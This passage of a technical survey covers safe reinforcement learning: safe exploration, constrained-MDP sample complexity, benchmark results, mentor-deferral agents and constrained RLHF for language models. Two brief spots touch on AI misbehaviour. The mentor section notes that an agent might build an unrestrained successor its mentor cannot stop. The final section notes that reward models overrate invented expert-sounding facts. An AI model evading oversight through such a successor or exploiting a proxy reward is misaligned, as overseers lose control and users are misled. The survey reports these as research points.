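An agent that only pursues reward within the policies it knows to be safe may never learn that others are safe too. Suppose a warehouse robot knows that aisles 1 to 3 are safe and gets the most reward in aisle 1. If it only maximises reward, it stays in aisle 1 and never gathers the measurements in aisle 3 that would show that aisle 4 is safe and offers more reward. ACTSAFE first spends a fixed number of episodes on the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, then maximises reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this finds a near-optimal policy in finitely many episodes and keeps expected cost within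 budget throughout. They assume smooth dynamics, which lets the agent judge an untried policy from the results of similar ones. They also warn that safety filters alone can leave an agent exploring arbitrarily badly.

### Keeping a way back

Many exploration methods assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because it cannot fly again afterward. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead requires the agent to keep its ability to return home, with a probability that the designer chooses.

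The agent has a belief $\beta$ about the unknown transition probabilities $P$. It leaves its home state $s_0$ following an outbound policy $\pi_o$, and at a random time $T$ its operator recalls it. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big] \ge \delta.$$

$S_T$ is the agent's state at the recall, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 otherwise. The left side is therefore the probability of getting home, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about the world. Here $\delta$ is a probability of success, such as 0.9, whereas in $(1-\delta)$-safety it was a probability of failure.

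Simpler definitions of safety fail. Suppose a rover can enter a canyon through a gate that, with probability 90%, always opens from the inside and otherwise never does. The rover has a 90% chance of getting out, but if it planned with average transition probabilities, it would treat each attempt as an independent 90% chance and calculate that it was certain to get out eventually. Requiring only that a way back exists is also not enough. If the exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong choice is fatal, a way back always exists, but the rover finds it only half the time. A designer can't simply list safe actions either, because crossing an icy slope once may be acceptable, while crossing it every day will almost certainly end in a fall.

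Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm therefore works with a lower bound on the probability of return, which is much easier to compute. It uses the average transition probabilities $p$, but adds a correction for each action whose results are uncertain:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\{0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\}\big].$$

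The correction is zero if the agent knows the probabilities and negative if it doesn't. The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the best lower bound from each state. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the bound at $\delta$ or above. After every step it updates its belief and plans again.

For the rover's gate, $\sigma$ is $-0.18$. The lower bound $v$ on the chance of getting out satisfies $v = -0.18 + 0.9 + 0.1v$, so $v = 0.8$, although the true chance is 0.9. If the designer required $\delta = 0.85$, the rover would never enter the canyon, even though the true chance meets that requirement.

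Caution can also help exploration, because a rover that gets stuck can't learn anything more. In experiments that included simulated Martian terrain, the safe method explored better than standard methods.

### Regret and sample complexity

To measure what learning costs, researchers add up the losses over all the episodes of training. Let $J^*_C$ be the safe optimum and $\pi_k$ the policy that the agent follows in episode $k$. After $K$ episodes,

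$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J^*_C - J(\pi_k)\big), \qquad \text{Violation}(K) = \max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big\}.$$

If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, so a hundred times as many episodes make it ten times smaller. Regret doesn't include the reward given up by requiring safety, because its baseline is the best safe policy. It can be negative if the agent gets extra reward by breaking the limit, so regret means little unless violations are reported too.

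This measure of violation lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. With a budget of 3 per episode, expected costs of 5 and 1 in two episodes give a total violation of zero. A stricter measure adds up only the excesses, which here gives 2. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) presents an algorithm for which both regret and this stricter violation grow like $\sqrt{K}$ when the constraint costs are random. The result holds even if no policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget.

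Sample complexity is the amount of data an algorithm needs to return, with high probability, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. It does not measure rewards or accidents during learning.

### Small violations or none

The amount of data needed depends heavily on whether the final policy may slightly exceed its cost budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares the two cases for a learner that can query a simulator for any state and action. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the bounds omit constants and logarithms.

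| Requirement | Expected cost of the final policy | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Any | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Relaxed feasibility | At most $d + \varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Strict feasibility | At most $d$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. If small violations are acceptable, learning with a constraint needs no more data than learning without one, up to constants and logarithms. Strict feasibility multiplies the bound by

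$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\zeta}\right)^2,$$

the square of the effective horizon divided by the Slater constant. For the three-speed robot with a budget of 3, the horizon is 10 and slow driving has zero cost, so $\zeta$ is 3 and the factor is about 11. With a budget of 0.3 it is about 1,100.

The factor comes from the margin, $\Delta$, by which a learner tightens its budget to allow for errors in its cost estimates. This margin lowers the best return by about $\Delta$ times the shadow price. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) bounds the shadow prices by roughly $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner must therefore keep $\Delta$ to about $\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$ and estimate costs to that accuracy instead of to $\varepsilon$. Errors shrink with the square root of the number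 of samples, so an estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as much data, and the accuracy required here multiplies the data by the factor above. When reward is measured as a long-run average, the margin in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) is proportional to $\varepsilon\zeta$, and the amount of data again grows with $1/\zeta^2$.

Vaswani and colleagues construct problems in which every algorithm needs at least as many samples as the strict bound, up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in general. These problems are deliberately hard, so a particular robot may need far fewer samples.

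A robot in the real world can reach a state only by taking actions that lead there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that strict feasibility still requires more episodes than relaxed feasibility under this restriction. With episodes of $H$ steps, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes under relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ under strict feasibility.

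Strict feasibility applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is designed to underestimate costs where it has little data, which encourages exploration but means that the policies it tries during training can exceed the budget. Strict feasibility therefore does not protect people near a robot while it is being trained.

### When the agent must learn what is safe

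Sometimes the safety limit itself is unknown. A self-driving car may enter a country with different traffic laws, and nobody knows the safe dose of a new drug in advance. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) let the agent estimate the limit from noisy observations, with a margin of error that shrinks as data accumulates. If the estimated cost budget is 10, give or take 2, a pessimistic agent plans for 8 and an optimistic one for 12.

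With high probability, every policy that meets the pessimistic limit also meets the true one, and every policy that meets the true limit also meets the optimistic one. The best return therefore cannot fall as the limit moves from pessimistic to true to optimistic. Zuo and He prove that regret and total violation both grow like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, much as they would with a known limit. They also find that stricter settings reduce violations but can increase regret. The reward lost to pessimism should shrink with the margin, so most of the loss should occur early in learning.

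An agent may instead know the limit but not which actions exceed it. Zuo and colleagues study this case, limiting the average cost of each step and using the stricter measure of violation. Their bound on regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, and so does their bound on violation in the worst case. If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the violation bound grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. The agent needs many trials to rule out actions whose costs are barely too high, or actions that rarely lead to a state from which it cannot continue safely. The paper's lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty.

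#### No violations in any episode

Some algorithms keep every policy they try within the limit. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) combine optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost. With high probability, the policies in all $T$ episodes are safe, and the final policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their agent balances several rewards, so the shortfall is measured on a combined score.

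To avoid any violation while learning, the agent must start with a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, such as a slow rule-based driving program. It also needs that policy's costs, which it can estimate safely if they are unknown. If it has no such policy, it must find a safe one by trial, and the total violation is then bounded by a constant instead of being zero.

The three-speed robot shows why a safe starting policy is useful. Suppose slow driving is known to have no cost, and the robot is testing a speed whose total cost could be anything up to 10. With an expected-cost budget of 3, it can choose the untested speed at random in 30% of its runs and stay within budget even if that speed's cost is 10. With a budget of 0.3, it can do so in only 3% of runs, so a small Slater constant also slows down safe experiments.

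That trick works because "zero violation" here refers only to each policy's expected cost. Under hard safety, the robot would have to know that the new speed couldn't cause a failure before trying it even once.

### The safety paradox

When an agent learns from its own safety violations, a safer policy gives it fewer violations to learn from. Its estimates of which states are dangerous then get worse, and it enters those states again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

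Their analysis uses the measure $F = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$ from the discussion of discounted crashes, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $N$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and suppose the agent estimates $F$ by averaging $\gamma^N$ over $K$ independent runs from the same state. The first theorem bounds the relative error of the estimate $\hat F$:

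$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\hat F - F}{F}\right|\right] \le \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

A policy counts as safer in a state if its next step is less likely to bring the agent closer to a violation. The second theorem shows that in states far from a violation, a safer policy has at least as large a $\sigma$. It assumes that the distance to a violation changes by a limited amount per step, that each step has at least a 50% chance of bringing the agent closer, and that the first stage of the approach is only weakly correlated with the rest. Safer policies also take longer to fail, so $\mu$ rises and the error bound grows.

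A simple case suggests that the error itself grows, which a growing upper bound alone doesn't prove. For a car that crashes with a fixed probability at each step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 runs, the typical relative error of $\hat F$ is about 0.9% if the crash probability is 10% and about 22% if it is 0.1%. The theorem's bound changes in the same direction as the error but is too loose to estimate its size, since it is above two million in the 0.1% case. The theorem also covers only states from which both policies are certain to fail eventually, so it doesn't apply where a policy can stay safe forever.

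The proposed remedy is to train a second policy that violates the constraint on purpose. This "dual" policy collects half the data whenever the share of safe states rises above 95%. Training keeps it close to the main policy, and the algorithm reweights its data to match what the main policy would have seen. On 14 simulated robot tasks, the method had the lowest average cost of the nine that Yang and colleagues compared. Its return was almost the same as without the dual policy, so the deliberate violations improved safety but added little or no reward. In most tasks, the dual policy gave the agent about ten times as many violations to learn from, and on the four tasks where the researchers checked, the agent estimated danger more accurately.

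Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, where extra crashes do no damage. It makes the final policy safer by making training less safe, which rules it out for a robot learning among people.

### Deferring to a mentor

An agent can also learn about danger from others. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent for environments where mistakes may be irreversible and the agent may not see the full state. In such environments, an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Their agent leaves exploration to one or more trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs.

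The agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as $-L$, for some large number $L$. After long experience of good rewards, it expects that a new scheme could improve them only slightly but, as far as it knows, could also make them much worse. Whenever the best value it can expect falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor takes over for a step.

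A mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. At step $t$, a takeover begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a mentor is in charge roughly a fifth of the time around step one million and about 3% of the time around step one billion.

#### What the regret bound compares

The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, the expected number of steps among the first $T$ at which the agent's value is at least $\varepsilon$ below the best mentor's grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. Ebtekar and Cohen call this regret of order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, although it counts the steps on which the agent lags rather than the reward it loses.

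This regret is also measured against a mentor, not the best safe policy. If the best mentor earns 0.6 per step and the best safe policy earns 0.9, the theorem allows the agent to earn 0.3 less per step than that policy forever. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current state. If the agent has driven into a crater that no mentor could escape, it does as well as a mentor would from there, so its regret stops growing.

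#### What the safety guarantee covers

The bound on regret therefore needs a separate guarantee against irreversible mistakes. Let $E$ be an event that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$ such that, if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent's own reward-seeking policy never brings about $E$ before a mentor has done so. The reason is that among the environments the agent considers possible are some in which rewards drop to $-L$ as soon as $E$ first happens. If $E$ is simple to describe, those environments carry enough weight to make the agent hand over control. A mentor needs to know only one safe action at that point, and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

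The guarantee covers new events, harmful or not. Once a mentor has caused an accident, protection against further accidents of the same kind weakens with each repetition. A disaster that takes a long program to describe may not be covered at all. The agent also avoids simple new events that would be good, so if no mentor can achieve a result, the agent may never achieve it either.

Protecting against more complicated events requires a larger $L$, which slows learning. Each extra bit in $K(E)$ doubles the required $L$. The main terms in the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall scale like $L^2T^{2/3}$, so the average per step scales like $L^2/T^{1/3}$. Doubling $L$ quadruples this average, and the agent needs 64 times as many steps to bring it back down. This is an upper bound, so the true slowdown may be milder.

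No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

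## What do safe and unsafe agents earn in experiments?

On many standard tasks, the trained agents that break the safety limit most also earn the most reward. On other tasks, the safer agent earns more, often because the less safe one learned badly.

### Separate scores for reward and cost

Because Safety Gym keeps reward and cost separate, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return, the final policy's cost, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. If a robot breaks a thousand vases before it learns to avoid them, its final cost can be zero, but the broken vases still raise its cost rate. Safety Gym also rearranges the objects at the start of each episode, so an agent can't score well by memorising one safe route.

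Ray and his co-authors also trained PPO and TRPO without constraints, to show that doing well at the tasks doesn't automatically make an agent safe. If it did, they couldn't use the benchmark to distinguish good safety methods from useless ones.

The current version of the benchmark comes from Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*. Its robots drive to goals, press buttons and push boxes, and they incur costs for entering hazardous areas, disturbing fragile vases or touching pillars. Two other tasks make reward and safety conflict by design. In Velocity, a robot earns more by moving faster but has a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle but may not cross a boundary, so the best permitted path follows only certain segments. (In Oh and colleagues' version, the whole circle lay inside the wall.)

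A common cost budget is 25 per episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this budget allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step navigation episode.

### Half the cost of an unconstrained agent

In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set each budget at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. Their method starts to penalise the agent shortly before it reaches the budget. The table compares it with two of the paper's six baselines: TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training, and IPO, which uses a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. Each cell gives the mean return over six seeds, with the mean cost in brackets.

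| Task | Cost of unconstrained TRPO | Budget | Preemptive penalty | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 500 | 250 | 1,342 (239) | 1,307 (259) | 1,096 (247) |
| Walker | 666 | 333 | 3,572 (313) | 2,785 (295) | 3,138 (344) |
| Ant | 930 | 465 | 3,752 (449) | 3,444 (467) | 3,966 (505) |
| HalfCheetah | 900 | 450 | 3,747 (432) | 3,303 (515) | 3,835 (476) |

On Hopper and Walker, the new method earned the most of the seven methods and stayed within budget. On Ant and HalfCheetah, IPO earned the most but went over budget. These rankings are uncertain because the 95% intervals of the two highest returns overlap on every task. The budgets halved the cost of unconstrained TRPO, but the results leave out its return, so they don't show how much reward was lost.

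*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares groups of vehicles trained with and without a safety constraint in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. After 2,000 training episodes, the constrained group earned about as much total reward as the unconstrained group, which was trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. Vehicles in this simulator earn more by avoiding crashes and staying on the road, so even the unconstrained group had a reason to drive safely.

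### A budget of zero

A budget of 25 makes little sense if each unit of cost is a collision with a person. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) therefore sets the budget to zero. At each update, the method finds the largest reduction in cost available among policies close to the current one. It requires a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. If the share is 100%, the method becomes CPO.

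They compared it with 11 other constrained methods on eight tasks at the benchmark's hardest level, with five seeds and 20 million training steps. The table gives mean returns, with mean costs in brackets, for six of the methods. FOCOPS and C3PO are two other ways of keeping policy updates within a budget.

| Method | Point Push | Point Goal | Car Circle | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.43 (8.0) | 2.4 (18) | 7.5 (0.28) | 860 (0.0003) |
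| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.47 (27) | 2.8 (42) | 8.7 (22) | 890 (2.9) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −0.65 (9.3) | 0.11 (17) | 13 (18) | 160 (2.1) |
| CPO | −1.6 (5.8) | −1.5 (9.3) | 0.96 (0.98) | 880 (0) |
| FOCOPS | −0.29 (35) | 6.5 (88) | 8.4 (3.9) | 970 (0.093) |
| C3PO | −0.18 (6.3) | −0.06 (7.3) | 5.1 (0.53) | 1,600 (0.48) |

None of the 12 methods reached an average cost of zero on any navigation task, so although some of the agents are safer than others, none meets the condition for safety.

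On Point Goal, return mostly rose with cost. CUP had the highest return of all 12 methods, 7.2, and the highest cost, 110. On Car Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian earned nearly twice the return of SB-TRPO but had over sixty times the cost. On Point Push, SB-TRPO earned the highest return of all the methods and had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian's results on that task varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.31.

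Kanwar and colleagues also report the share of episodes with no violations, and a "safe reward" that counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. In Point Goal, CUP had no violations in 15% of episodes, and its return was 7.2 but its safe reward was 0.95. SB-TRPO had no violations in 68% of episodes, and its safe reward was 1.6.

### Trade-off curves

Researchers can also vary how strict a single method is. Mani and colleagues did this on two tasks, turning a pen in a robot hand without dropping it and running on four legs without falling. They plotted each agent's final return against its total failures during training. As the settings became stricter, failures and return both fell for every algorithm.

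This curve can differ from the curve of the safe optimum against the budget, though the two look alike. For CPO, a stricter setting meant a lower budget, which can reduce the best return a safe policy can earn. For another algorithm, Conservative Safety Critics, it meant a larger starting penalty on cost. The starting penalty changes how training goes but not the budget, so the safe optimum is the same at every point on that algorithm's curve. The return fell because the agent explored less or because it no longer broke the limit to earn reward.

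Mani and colleagues also gave CPO an estimate of how many steps the agent was from danger. With this input, CPO earned more reward for the same number of failures, so plain CPO had been losing more reward than that level of safety required.

In two other experiments, researchers varied a setting of the algorithm and kept the budget fixed. SB-TRPO requires a set share of the possible cost reduction. Kanwar and colleagues varied that share from 60% to 90% and found a nearly linear relationship between reward and the share of episodes without violations. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions*, which used simulated running robots and a budget of 25, a lower weight on safety raised reward but led to frequent violations. These curves can help an engineer choose a setting, but they don't measure how much reward an agent loses by being safe, because some of the policies on them exceed the budget.

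### A safety layer that raised returns

The clearest case of a safe agent beating an unconstrained one comes from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They added a safety layer to DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. A small neural network learns how each action $a$ changes a safety signal $\bar c$, such as the position of a ball in a box. Its prediction is

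$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

where $g(s)$ is the network's output in state $s$. If the prediction exceeds a limit $C$, the layer replaces the action with the closest one that meets the limit:

$$a^* = a - k\,g(s), \qquad k = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right\}.$$

Suppose a ball is at 0.85, its limit is 0.9, and $g$ is 0.1. An action of 1 would take it to 0.95. The formula gives $k = 0.05/0.01 = 5$, so the layer lowers the action to $1 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ and the ball stops at 0.9. The formula assumes that the agent is about to break at most one limit at a time.

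In two Ball tasks, the agent had to keep a ball close to a moving target. In two Spaceship tasks, it earned a reward of 1,000 for reaching a target and nothing otherwise. An episode ended if the ball left its box or the spaceship touched a wall. Over ten seeds per task, the agent with the safety layer never broke a limit while learning the task. It earned the highest return on both Ball tasks and was the only agent that learned a good policy on the Spaceship tasks.

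### Why the safer agent can score higher

#### Episodes that end at a failure

An agent whose episodes end at the first failure loses any later reward, as Oh and colleagues' SAC agent did. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps but has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step. It earns 1,000 if the episode continues after a violation, but about 632 on average if the first violation ends the episode. A safe agent that earns 0.8 per step earns 800 either way, so the rule for ending episodes decides which agent scores higher.

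This applies to all four of Dalal and colleagues' tasks. It doesn't explain the Point Push result, because navigation episodes in Safety Gymnasium continue after a violation. That is how CUP could reach an average cost of 110.

#### Fewer wasted trials

Failures that end an episode also reduce what the agent can learn. A spaceship that keeps hitting walls goes back to the start each time, so it rarely reaches the target and rarely gets a reward to learn from. With the safety layer, it keeps moving until it happens to reach the target.

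The Ball tasks support this explanation. Plain DDPG learned a reasonable policy without help in the one-dimensional task, where the target can only be to the left or right. In three dimensions, where reward is harder to find, it did so only in its best runs. However, avoiding failures can also hinder an agent's learning because it sees fewer examples of danger, as in the safety paradox.

#### A smaller search space

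Ray and colleagues argue that learning algorithms need less data when they search "a narrower and more useful set" of solutions, and that separating rules from goals narrows the set in this way. Dalal and colleagues similarly suggest that their layer guides exploration toward policies that meet the limits.

CPO's results show that a narrower search can also lower reward. With a budget of zero, CPO first reduces cost without regard to reward. Once it finds a very cautious policy, it gets stuck, because improving reward usually requires passing through policies with a higher cost than the budget allows. Its updates were mostly perpendicular to the direction that would raise reward, or pointed away from it. SB-TRPO, which restricts its search less, earned a reward of 2.4 on Point Goal against CPO's −1.5, but its cost was also higher.

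A constraint helps the search only if it allows good policies that the algorithm can reach by small steps. The walls in Dalal's tasks leave an open space around the target, so such policies are easy to reach.

#### Extra safety information

To test the effect of safety information, Mani and colleagues held the constraint fixed and trained four constrained algorithms with and without the estimate of steps to danger, using five seeds. On an easier level of Point Goal, the estimate raised CPO's return from 6.25 to 11.63 and lowered its cost rate by about 7%. All four algorithms had higher returns and lower cost rates with the estimate on all four tasks.

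CPO benefited from a full distribution over the number of steps to danger, learned from the agent's past policies as well as its current one. A single number for the chance of failure under the current policy did not help, apparently because CPO already estimates something similar. The benefit was larger when the agent had to work from camera images, where CPO's return rose from 2.54 to 8.13.

Dalal's safety layer also had information that plain DDPG lacked, because its network had already learned to predict how actions move the agent toward the walls. Some of the layer's advantage may come from that knowledge. One could measure how much by giving an unconstrained agent the same predictions as input.

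#### An undertrained baseline

In the Spaceship tasks, plain DDPG never learned a reasonable policy, so its score is a poor guide to what an agent can earn without a safety layer. More training might not have helped, because an agent can stop improving long before it reaches the optimum. Kanwar and colleagues found their method kept improving with longer training while the rival methods levelled off. Yet CPO's return on Point Goal was negative, while a robot that stood still would earn about 0 and, unless it started in a hazard, would have a lower cost than CPO.

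Even the best agents in a paper may be far from optimal. In one 2026 experiment on Hopper, C3PO earned 1,600 at a cost of 0.48. In another, by Yang and colleagues, none of the seven agents earned more than 1,342 with a budget of 250. If both experiments used the same version of Hopper and the same cost signal, C3PO's policy would also meet the budget of 250, so all seven agents were well below the safe optimum. They trained for 10 million steps, half as long as C3PO.

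### Why the subset argument still holds

None of these results contradicts the subset argument, because an unconstrained agent could choose the same actions as DDPG with a safety layer and earn the same return.

In the Spaceship tasks, the best policy overall is safe, because a ship that touches a wall before reaching the target earns nothing. Requiring safety therefore doesn't lower the highest achievable expected reward, and the difference in scores comes entirely from training. If anything, the layer slightly restricts the agent, because it starts to correct the ship a little before the ship reaches a wall.

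Kanwar and Yang compare constrained agents with one another. An agent that went over budget was still trained to stay within it, so its return doesn't estimate what an agent could earn if it ignored safety. When a safer agent earns more, the result shows that one safety method trained better than another.

### What a fair comparison needs

The safe and unsafe agents should get the same amount of training, including any preparation. Dalal's safety layer learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions before the main training began. Those episodes could end in violations, which the count of zero violations doesn't include. Oh and colleagues' filters had similar preparation.

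The baselines also need suitable settings. Kanwar and colleagues gave every baseline a budget of zero, although most of those methods were designed for positive budgets. A Lagrangian method lowers its penalty only when cost is under budget, which can't happen with a budget of zero because cost is never negative. The agent may therefore stay too cautious for the rest of training. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) uses a more demanding test and claims results comparable or superior to those of "highly tuned" constrained baselines.

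All agents should be scored on the same reward, with no hidden penalty for failure. Dalal and colleagues also tried a version of DDPG with a penalty for going near the walls, and report highly negative returns for it in the Spaceship tasks. The task never gives a negative reward, so those scores must include the penalty and aren't on the same scale as the others. Kanwar's safe reward also contains a penalty, since an episode loses its whole return after one violation. It is a useful measure of safe performance, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary reward an agent gives up. Ending episodes at a failure also acts like a penalty, so researchers should let episodes continue where possible, or report results both with and without early endings.

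Returns should be reported alongside costs, and the choice of safety measure can change which agent looks safer. In Kanwar's experiment on a swimming task, a method called P3O had a return of 110 and a mean cost of 0.22, while SB-TRPO had a return of 49 and a mean cost of 0.87. P3O did better on both measures, but SB-TRPO completed 98% of its episodes without a violation, compared with 88% for P3O. SB-TRPO therefore broke the limit less often, but by more when it did.

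Finally, the unconstrained agent must come close to the best return it could earn. If a safe agent beats it, researchers can copy the safe agent, remove the constraint and continue training. They should train a second copy for just as long with the constraint on, because extra training alone may raise the return. If the copy without the constraint ends up earning much more than the copy with it, the constraint was reducing reward, even though the safe agent earned more than the original unconstrained agent.

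## Does the argument hold for language models, whose reward is only a proxy?

A safety constraint can't raise the highest reward available to a language model trained by reinforcement learning, just as it can't for any other agent. But the reward for a chatbot's answer usually comes from a second neural network that predicts what people would prefer, and those predictions are sometimes wrong. A constraint can therefore lower the reward a language model earns while making its answers better.

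### Text generation as a CMDP

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes writing as a constrained MDP. The state is all the text so far, including the user's request. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. If the text so far is "Water freezes at zero", the model might add "degrees". A special token ends the text. The transitions are deterministic, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The costs measure harm, and each has its own budget. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) uses helpfulness as the reward and harms such as toxic language as the costs.

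In practice, designers usually score a whole response instead of each token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to earn a high score from the reward model. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a second learned model that scores harm. If $x$ is the user's request and $y$ is the response, the problem is

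$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d,$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness score and $c$ is the harm score. Training uses a Lagrangian penalty that changes as the model learns.

This is an expected-cost budget, so harmless responses can make up for harmful ones, especially since scores can be negative. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead counts a response as safe only if its own cost is at most zero. Suppose nine responses have a cost of −1 each and a tenth has a cost of 5. Their average is −0.4, which meets a budget of zero, although the tenth response is unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that *Safe RLHF* also offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even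 the average limit.

### What the subset argument says about a chatbot

The best constrained model can't score higher than the best unconstrained one on the quantity that both maximise. For most chatbots, that quantity isn't the reward alone. Designers also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

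$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and large if the new model often gives responses that the reference model almost never gives.

With this penalty, a constraint can raise the reward itself. Suppose the reference model gives a rude response 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time. The polite response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, while the rude one has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best unconstrained model is polite about 23% of the time. A cost budget of 0.5 forces it to be polite at least half the time, which raises its average reward from 0.23 to 0.5. But its penalty rises from 0.07 to 0.51, so the reward minus the penalty falls from 0.16 to −0.01, as the subset argument implies.

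### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose policy A scores 10 on the reward model but has a true value of only 2 to the people who use it. Policy B is safe, scores 7 and has a true value of 6. A safety constraint that rules out A and allows B lowers the proxy reward by 3 and raises the true value by 4.

| Policy | Proxy score | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unsafe) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
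| B (safe) | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C (safe) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Let $P(\pi)$ be a policy's proxy score and $T(\pi)$ its true value. The subset argument holds for each measure separately, so the highest $T$ among safe policies can't exceed the highest $T$ among all policies. But training optimizes $P$, and the policy with the highest $P$ may have a low $T$. If there were also an unsafe policy with $P = 9$ and $T = 8$, a designer who could measure $T$ would choose it over B. A designer with only the proxy would still get A without a safety constraint and B with one.

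The change in true value when B replaces A is

$$T(B) - T(A) = \big[P(B) - P(A)\big] + \big[(P(A) - T(A)) - (P(B) - T(B))\big] = -3 + 7 = 4.$$

The constraint therefore helps if it reduces the reward model's overestimate by more than it reduces the proxy score. This is most likely if the constraint rules out responses that the reward model overrates. For example, some reward models give high scores to responses containing invented facts that sound expert. A limit on unsupported claims would rule out those responses, but a limit on swearing would not.

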